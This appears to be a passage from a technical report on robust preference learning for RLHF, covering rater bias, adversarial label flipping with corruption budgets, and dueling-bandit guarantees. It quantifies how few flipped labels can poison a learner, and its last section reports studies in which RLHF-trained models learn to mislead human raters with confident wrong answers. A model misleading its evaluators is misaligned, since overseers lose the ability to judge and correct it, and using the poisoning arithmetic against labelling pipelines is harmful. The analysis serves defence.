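If ordinary raters share a bias, the developer may do better to pay for fewer, more careful judgements. In the example with misled raters, the first ordinary label provides 0.056 bits for about $1 at Lambert's prices, while a label from an expert who is never misled provides 0.160 bits for about $10, so it makes sense to start with ordinary raters. After many ordinary labels, another one provides almost no information, but an expert's label still provides 0.104 bits.

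Giving raters more time might also help. According to Xing's formula, when raters notice little of what matters, the information in a label grows with the square of their attention. If doubling the time per comparison halves the number of labels, it yields more information in total only when attention rises by more than 41%. Experiments would need to test whether extra time raises attention that much.

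The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this among several open questions about systematic human error. AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda also asks whether it would help to:

- give more weight to confident raters
- pool the judgements of several people
- let raters discuss a response before judging it
- let them question the model
- have two copies of the model argue about the answer

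These proposals might differ in how well they handle the misled raters in the example. Pooling removes only independent errors, and weighting by confidence helps only if misled raters feel less sure than others. Discussion could expose a shared mistake if one person has noticed it, but it could also spread one person's mistake to the group. Debate could draw attention to a hidden flaw, although AISI cites earlier experiments in which dishonest debaters won with ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

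AI assistance has a similar weakness, since raters may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Combining several AI judges does not necessarily solve the problem either. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), a model learned to combine judges' scores to match simulated human ratings. It tolerated some noise, but its performance fell sharply when half of its training ratings were systematically too high or too low.

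Another option is to let AI provide the easy labels and save trusted raters for the rest. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on mathematics and physics problems. The language model answers each question eight times, and the most common answer becomes the preferred response and the least common one the rejected response. If the answers mostly agree, the model usually labels the pair itself, but if they mostly disagree, the pair may be sent to a trusted "oracle" for checking.

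The model can also give the same wrong answer eight times, much as raters can share a bias. CoAct therefore sends the oracle some consistent answers too, choosing questions that look least like those the model has already answered correctly. By the fourth round, 83% to 87% of the consistent answers it selected were wrong, depending on the dataset.

With 300 oracle labels per round, CoAct raised the accuracy of a Llama model on school mathematics problems from 24% to 44% after four rounds. The best alternative reached 39% and random selection 35%. On harder problems, CoAct did worse than the alternatives at first, probably because the model's own labels were too unreliable.

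The oracle, however, was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers. Questions about helpfulness or style have no answer key, so human experts would have to replace GPT-5. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* were experts, yet lengthening the worse document changed many of their choices. If there is a 10% chance that all the experts are misled together, even unlimited labels from them provide at most 0.53 bits of information. AISI's agenda covers an even harder case, in which the model knows more than any of its raters, so hiring better experts cannot solve the problem.

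### Planning for a wrong model

The remaining approach measures how informative a query would be if the learner's model were wrong by up to some limit, and it does not require a description of the bias. Suppose the chance that all raters are misled together could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. Unlimited labels for the pair would then provide between 0.12 and 0.53 bits, and a cautious learner would plan for 0.12. If the chance could be as high as 50%, the worst case would be zero bits.

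Go and Isaac (2022), in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, apply this idea to errors in the prior. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, extend it to errors in the model of how answers arise. They imagine an opponent who changes the learner's model, up to a fixed limit, to make the chosen queries as uninformative as possible. The learner picks the queries that remain most informative despite these changes.

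The solution also changes how the learner updates its beliefs. The learner raises the probability of each answer to a power α between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior. A smaller α means less trust in the model. If α is 0.5, a label in the two-response example shifts the log odds by 0.5 instead of 1, and its robust information is 0.084 bits instead of 0.160.

This makes the learner more cautious but does not protect it from a consistent bias. In the length example, an α of 0.5 reduces the typical odds against the truth after 25 labels from 100,000 to 1 to about 320 to 1. The learner still reaches the same wrong conclusion, but it needs twice as many labels. For the learner that allowed a 20% chance of shared error, the odds against the truth stopped at 4 to 1.

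Abdulsamad and colleagues tested their robust method on simulated trials that each divided 100 people between two options, A and B. In each trial, a random shift changed the success rate of everyone in a group. This resembles shared rater bias, except that the shifts average out over many trials. The standard method put 41 people in group A and had an average error of 0.106. With an α of 0.147, the robust method put nobody in group A and had an error of 0.071.

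Most of this improvement seems to come from the more cautious update, not from the choice of design. At the same α, a related method from *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) put 39 people in group A, almost the same number as the standard method, and its error was 0.076. In that paper's own experiments, the method could match standard design when the model was correct and tended to do better when the model was wrong.

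*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) adds a penalty when the selected queries differ too much from a reference set. A developer could use a sample of real users' prompts as that set. The penalty would limit the imbalance that Du and colleagues describe, in which selection brings out errors that normally cancel, but it would not affect a bias that is just as strong in the reference set.

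A developer using the worst-case method also has to choose α. If it is too high, the learner is overconfident, and if it is too low, every query looks nearly worthless. Abdulsamad and colleagues call α a subjective choice and leave open how to adjust it as data accumulates. If the raters share a bias, more labels from them may not help with that adjustment, because the labels may not reveal the bias.

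## What can be guaranteed when some answers are adversarial?

A learner can limit the damage from false answers without identifying them if it has a rough upper bound on their number. This bound, called the corruption budget C, is the largest number of answers that the learner assumes an adversary can change.

### What the adversary can see and change

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) applies such a budget to numerical rewards, where C is the total amount by which an adversary shifts them. C multiplies the regret bound in that paper, but only adds a term to the bounds of later algorithms. For comparisons, C can be the number of flipped labels, because every flip changes a label by the same amount.

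The guarantees also depend on what the adversary knows. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes weak corruption, where the adversary must commit before seeing the learner's choice, from strong corruption, where it can wait until after.

| Adversary | What it knows when it acts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Earlier queries and answers, but not the next pair | C labels |
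| Strong | The pair and the honest answer | C labels |
| Unlimited | The pair and the honest answer | None |

No algorithm can guarantee anything against an unlimited adversary. If the adversary flips every label, a response that honest raters prefer 73% of the time wins 27% of the time, the same rate as if it were the worse response and every rater were honest. Kirschner and Krause's guarantee allows a change in every round, but only an offset that doesn't depend on the learner's current choice and so cancels in comparisons. The guarantee doesn't cover flipped labels, because the direction of a flip depends on the honest answer.

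### How many flips it takes

Suppose A is better than B by 1, so honest raters pick A 73% of the time. A strong adversary leaves B's wins alone and flips some of A's. Changing 23% of all labels gives each response 50% of the wins and erases the preference. Changing 46% gives B 73% of the wins, reversing the honest result. The learner then receives the same pattern of labels as in the earlier length example and becomes just as confident in the wrong response.

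| True score difference | Honest preference | Labels changed to erase it | Labels changed to mirror it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 12% | 24% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 46% |
| 2 | 88% | 38% | 76% |
| 3 | 95% | 45% | 91% |

Close comparisons are the cheapest to reverse, although reversing them also does the least harm.

A malicious rater is weaker than the adversary in the table because the rater sees the pair but not what an honest rater would have said. Some malicious votes for B therefore change nothing, since an honest rater would have picked B too. If malicious raters always pick B, they need to supply 32% of the labels to reduce a 73% preference for A to an even split, and 63% to turn it into a 73% preference for B.

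### Why saving labels raises exposure

Asghari and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of a system trained on 200,000. If an attacker can insert 2,000 false labels, they make up about 1% of the larger dataset but about 10% of the smaller one. Using fewer labels doesn't increase the attacker's share if they instead control a fixed fraction of the raters. If one rater in a hundred is malicious, that rater supplies about 1% of the labels in either dataset.

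A learner that stops collecting labels once it reaches a set confidence level is especially easy to mislead. In the example where two scores differ by 1, the learner reaches 95% confidence when one response leads by three labels, which takes about six honest labels. An adversary who acts from the start needs only three answers in a row for B. Honest raters would choose B in about 0.8 of those three answers anyway, so the adversary has to flip only 2.2 on average. If the developer instead collects 25 labels and takes the majority, the adversary has to flip about six.

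A predictable selection rule also lets an adversary predict which comparisons matter. In the earlier example with four responses, IDS requests labels only for A against B, the two candidates for best response, while random selection divides its labels among all six pairs.

| Selection | Labels bought | Labels for A and B | Flips that erase the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, and the adversary knows which pair matters | 60 | 10 | 2.3 |
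| Random, and the adversary doesn't know | 60 | 10 | 14, spread over all pairs |
| IDS | 60 | 60 | 14 |
| IDS | 10 | 10 | 2.3 |

For the same number of labels, IDS is no easier to attack than random selection, and it is harder to attack for an adversary who knows which pair matters. IDS becomes more vulnerable when it is used to collect fewer labels. With ten labels, an adversary needs only 2.3 flips and no knowledge of the problem, since every query concerns the crucial pair. The randomness in IDS offers no protection here, because its only alternative to querying that pair is to show one response twice, which involves no label.

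### Limiting the influence of each label

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, give an algorithm that tolerates a strong adversary. They call it Robust Contextual Dueling Bandits (RCDB). It assumes that scores are linear in d known features. In each round it:

1. Fits the scores to the earlier labels, giving some labels less weight than others.
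2. Chooses the pair with the highest value of (sum of the two estimated scores) + β × u, where u measures the uncertainty about the difference between the scores and β sets the reward for exploring.
3. Receives a label, which the adversary may have flipped after seeing the pair and the honest answer.
4. Gives that label the weight w = min(1, α/u).

The weight falls as uncertainty rises, because a label on a poorly understood pair can move the estimates most. A false label can shift the fit by at most about w × u, and the formula keeps this product at or below α, so all C false labels can shift it by at most about αC. Di and colleagues set α in proportion to √d/C. This makes αC proportional to √d, about the size of the ordinary error from noisy labels, so the confidence intervals are hardly wider than they would be without an adversary.

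Suppose d is 4, C is 20 and the remaining constant is 1, so that α is 0.1.

| Uncertainty u | Weight w | Largest influence of one label | Information without weighting (u²) | Information with weighting (wu²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two columns use squared uncertainty as a rough measure of information. Weighting conflicts with the aim of IDS, which seeks out uncertain queries because their answers reveal the most. The uncertain query is worth 25 times as much as the other one without weighting, but only five times as much with it. RCDB bases its weights on the query, not the answer, and does not try to detect false labels, so honest labels lose influence too.

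#### The bound and what it costs

With high probability, RCDB's regret over T rounds is at most of the order

d√T/κ + dC/κ

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the price of learning from noisy labels and the second is the price of the adversary. The constant κ is the smallest slope of the curve that converts score differences into choice probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model this curve flattens quickly, so 1/κ is 9.5 if scores can differ by up to 2, 57 if they can differ by up to 4, and 405 if they can differ by up to 6.

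Di and colleagues' second algorithm, for the Bradley-Terry curve, removes 1/κ from the √T term but not from the C term. A strong adversary can concentrate its flips on lopsided pairs, where the curve is flattest and a small change in the win rate implies a large change in score. If one response is better by 3, flipping 7% of the labels makes it look better by only 2. Flipping the same share on a pair that differs by 1 lowers the apparent difference by about 0.34.

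They also prove that for every algorithm there is some problem on which regret is at least of the order (d√T + dC)/κ. An example shows why a term proportional to C is unavoidable. Suppose A and B have scores of 2 and 1 in unknown order, and the adversary flips just under a third of the better response's wins. Each response then wins half the time, so the labels give no information about which is better. This takes an average of 0.23 flips per comparison, so 100 flips last for about 433 comparisons. Until the flips run out, the learner has an expected regret of 1 per round, whether it compares A with B or guesses and shows one of them twice. Its regret is therefore at least about 4.3 × C. If the labelling budget for this prompt is 433 labels or fewer, the final choice is no better than chance.

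The bound is informative only when C is small compared with T/d. With d = 30 features and C = 2,000 false labels, dC is 60,000, ignoring constants and κ. That is 0.3 per round over T = 200,000 labels. Over 20,000 labels it is 3 per round, which is more than any learner could lose if scores differ by at most 1.

If false labels are a fixed share of the total, collecting more labels doesn't reduce this average. Something similar is true of datasets collected in advance. According to *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), the best guarantees for such datasets have an error proportional to the corrupted share ε when the data cover the possibilities evenly, but earlier work on RLHF achieved only √ε under weaker coverage. If ε is 1%, these errors are 0.01 and 0.1, before constants. Active selection deliberately covers the possibilities unevenly,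 so the weaker guarantee may be the one that applies.

#### When C is unknown

RCDB needs C in advance to set its weights. A developer who doesn't know C has to choose a tolerance instead. If the number of false labels is below the tolerance, the bound holds with the tolerance in place of C. If it is above, the guarantee no longer holds and regret may grow in proportion to T. A tolerance of √T leaves the order of the bound unchanged, but for 20,000 labels it covers only 141 false ones.

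No algorithm can avoid the choice entirely. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) cites a proof that an algorithm that isn't given C cannot have regret that grows linearly with C for every value of C at once.

Underestimating the share of adversarial labels is much worse than overestimating it. If an adversary flips 22% of the labels in the 73% example, A still wins 51% of the time, and a majority of about 5,500 labels is right 95% of the time. At 24%, the majority favours B, and collecting more labels only makes that result more certain. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves that the same asymmetry holds in general for deciding between two hypotheses from contaminated data. Even a slight underestimate of the contamination can make the standard robust test fail completely, while a slight overestimate can greatly increase the number of samples it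 needs.

The guarantee weakens further when labels arrive late. Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, extends the approach to delayed labels and observes that when data are scarce each label has "disproportionately high leverage". The regret bound is of order d(√T + C + D), where D can be as large as the square root of the total waiting time, counted in rounds. If a vendor delivers 20,000 labels in six equal batches, the average label waits about 1,700 rounds and D is about 5,800. That is far more than √T and nearly three times what 2,000 false labels would add.

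### Errors that fade, and duels between fixed options

Most raters aren't malicious, and a better guarantee may be possible when their errors shrink with experience. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*. In their model, an error of any kind can shift the apparent score difference in round t by at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.75 and the constant is 1, the largest possible shift falls to 0.32 by round 100 and 0.1 by round 10,000. A shift of 0.1 changes a 73% preference only to 71%, whereas flipping a label reverses the answer.

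Even so, Cheng and colleagues prove that in the worst case regret grows at least as fast as d × max(√T, T^ρ), even if the learner knows ρ. The total corruption is also of the order T^ρ, so this matches the regret that arbitrary corruption adds in other dueling problems. For a ρ of 0.75 and 10,000 rounds, T^ρ is 1,000, ten times √T. The errors leave the order of magnitude of the regret unchanged only if ρ is 0.5 or less, meaning they shrink at least as fast as 1/√t.

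Cheng and colleagues' algorithm achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. But it searches a continuous space in which the score has a single smooth peak, which poorly describes sixteen separate responses to a prompt. For that reason, they say only that their result "hints" that fading errors are no easier than arbitrary ones.

For a fixed list of options, Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, have a bound in which neither the number of options nor the number of features multiplies C. Their algorithm runs two copies of an ordinary bandit learner. Each copy picks one side of the duel and counts a defeat as its loss. Because each faces an opponent whose choices keep changing, both copies use a method designed for adversarial losses. If one option beats every other more than half the time, and its chance of beating option i is 1/2 + Δᵢ, the expected regret is at most

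the sum over the other options of (4 ln T + 12)/Δᵢ, plus smaller terms, plus 2C

Regret here is measured in win probability, averaged over the two options shown. Suppose there are sixteen options and the best one beats each of the others 73% of the time. The table compares the bound with the largest regret any learner could have.

| Rounds | Bound with no corruption | Bound when C is 2,000 | Largest possible regret |
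|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 46,200 |
| 20,000 | 3,400 | 7,400 | 4,600 |

A learner with 200,000 labels can again tolerate 2,000 units of corruption, but with 20,000 labels the bound guarantees nothing. Label counts this large suit choosing among sixteen language models better than choosing among sixteen responses to one prompt.

C has a different meaning in this bound than in RCDB's. Here it counts changes to the best option's results against every other option in each round, including duels that never take place, so corrupting all fifteen results in one round can add 15 to C. Di and colleagues also classify this work as assuming that the adversary acts before the learner chooses a pair, so the bound doesn't cover a malicious rater who reads both responses before answering.

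Saha and Gaillard's experiments involve no such adversary either, because they flipped 20% or 40% of the labels at random. Their algorithm had the lowest regret of the five they tried. Randomly flipping 40% of the labels reduces a 73% preference to 55%, which still identifies the better option. An adversary who chose which 40% to flip could reduce it to 33%.

### What the information ratio says about adversaries

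A result called minimax duality links the bound for IDS to the adversarial setting, even though the bound assumes a correct prior.

The best guarantee a learner can have against an unknown adversary equals the best result it can get against the hardest prior when it knows that prior. For example, an adversary might hide a prize behind one of two doors. A learner who tosses a coin to pick a door wins half the time, wherever the prize is. If the adversary also tosses a coin to place the prize, and the learner knows this, no strategy can win more than half the time.

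*Bandit Convex Optimisation* gives the corresponding theorem for bandit problems, which Lattimore and Szepesvári proved in 2019. It leads to a bound on adversarial regret in three steps:

1. Take any prior over sequences of losses. A learner who knows the prior can run IDS, and its expected regret is at most √(λHT), where λ limits the information ratio and H is the initial entropy of the best action over the whole sequence.
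2. If the same λ works for every prior, the bound holds for the hardest prior too.
3. By duality, some algorithm has regret no larger than this against every adversary.

For convex losses in d dimensions, this gives a bound of d^2.5 × √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The argument proves that a suitable algorithm exists without providing one, so it doesn't show that IDS with some convenient prior would withstand an adversary. The book describes another algorithm that achieves the bound, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently.

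#### Why this doesn't cover false labels

In that theorem, the adversary chooses the actual losses used to measure the learner's regret. If it gives option B the lowest loss in most rounds, the learner does well by playing B. But a rater who lies about two responses changes only the labels the learner sees. Suppose an adversary changes 46% of the labels so that B wins 73% of the time. A learner who always shows B has no regret according to the labels, but if A is truly better by 1, it has a regret of 2 in every round.

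In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, the adversary can change the true rewards from round to round and can also falsify the learner's observations, within a budget of C. Regret is calculated from the true rewards alone, and changes to those rewards don't count toward C.

A corruption budget C allows a crude conversion from regret measured by the corrupted labels to true regret. Saha and Gaillard show that true regret is larger by at most C. They also prove that regret measured by the corrupted labels is at most 4√(KT) + 1 for K options and T rounds, however the preferences change. For sixteen options and 20,000 rounds that bound is 2,264, so with a C of 2,000 the true regret is at most 4,264. This is lower than the 7,400 in the table above, but still 92% of the most any learner could lose.

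The IDS bound fails even if the learner's prior includes the adversary. While the adversary keeps A and B tied, a label provides no information about which is better, yet each round adds 1 to expected regret. The information ratio is then infinite, so no finite λ bounds it.

#### Whether any version of IDS has such a guarantee

As of late 2026, no published IDS rule for preference labels appears to have a regret bound under a corruption budget. Qi and colleagues come close by using IDS with Bradley-Terry labels, but they assume the posterior converges on the truth, which false labels can prevent. Kirschner and Krause allow adversarial offsets but not flipped labels.

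Robust versions of Thompson sampling, a related Bayesian method, have the right kind of guarantee, but for numerical rewards rather than comparisons. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) gives versions whose regret grows linearly with C when an adversary alters the rewards. In simulations with a C of 25, the regret of ordinary Thompson sampling and of an upper-confidence rule kept rising rapidly, while that of the robust versions rose slowly after the first few rounds.

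A robust IDS could combine Kirschner and Krause's rule with RCDB's weighted fit. The rule needs only estimated scores and confidence limits, and the weighted fit supplies both, even when a strong adversary has flipped some labels. But weighting also shrinks the denominator of the information ratio. In the RCDB example, it reduces the information from the uncertain query to a fifth, which makes that query's ratio five times as large, so the existing proof that the ratio stays small no longer works. A new proof might treat highly uncertain queries separately, since a learner can't keep finding them forever.

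### Responses that persuade without being better

Corruption budgets describe an outsider who tampers with a limited number of labels. Honest raters can also give false labels when the trained model misleads them. RLHF rewards whatever raters approve of, so if they usually prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, training makes confident wrong answers more common.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured this effect. Training raised human approval by 6% to 14% in question answering and programming but barely changed how often the answers were correct. The table shows how often people misjudged whether an answer was correct.

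| Task | Errors before RLHF | Errors after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Question answering, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first row, people did worse than chance. If errors in comparisons rose as much as they did in the programming task, a set of 20,000 labels would contain about 2,900 extra mistakes, compared with the 141 that RCDB can tolerate without weakening its guarantee. The number of extra mistakes would also grow in proportion to the number of labels, and in that case the bounds for corrupted duels provide no guarantee. Cheng and colleagues' model doesn't fit either, because it assumes that errors decline over time, while here training makes them more frequent.

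Those models date from 2024, but more recent experiments suggest that people are still easy to mislead. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. They accepted more answers as correct when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Showing raters the reasoning behind each response could therefore make their labels worse.

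Paying people for accuracy helps only partly. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports several experiments in which people could decline to answer. When accuracy earned nothing, participants with access to AI advice answered more questions and felt more confident than people without it, but were correct about a third as often. Some replaced correct answers with the AI's wrong ones. When accuracy earned a reward, participants asked for advice less often and made fewer mistakes, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

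A model's good record can make its errors more persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an adviser tried to persuade participants of an answer, which was sometimes false. Language-model advisers were more persuasive if they had been helpful earlier, but human advisers were not. Human advisers were least persuasive when they argued for claims they believed to be false, and the advantage of arguing for the truth was clearest among them. Raters who rely on signs that an adviser doubts its own claim may find fewer of them in a model's answers.

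These experiments tested judgements of single answers and advice in conversation, so they don't show how often a persuasive wrong response would win a side-by-side comparison, where a correct response might expose the mistake. But if the wrong response wins consistently, repeating the comparison soon adds no useful information and the selection rule stops choosing it, as with any shared bias. If the system always samples from the latest model, the next batch of candidates then contains more persuasive wrong responses.

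In the 2024 experiments reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, models trained on a more accurate reward gave wrong answers that misled people far less often. These results suggest intervening on the judgement behind the reward.
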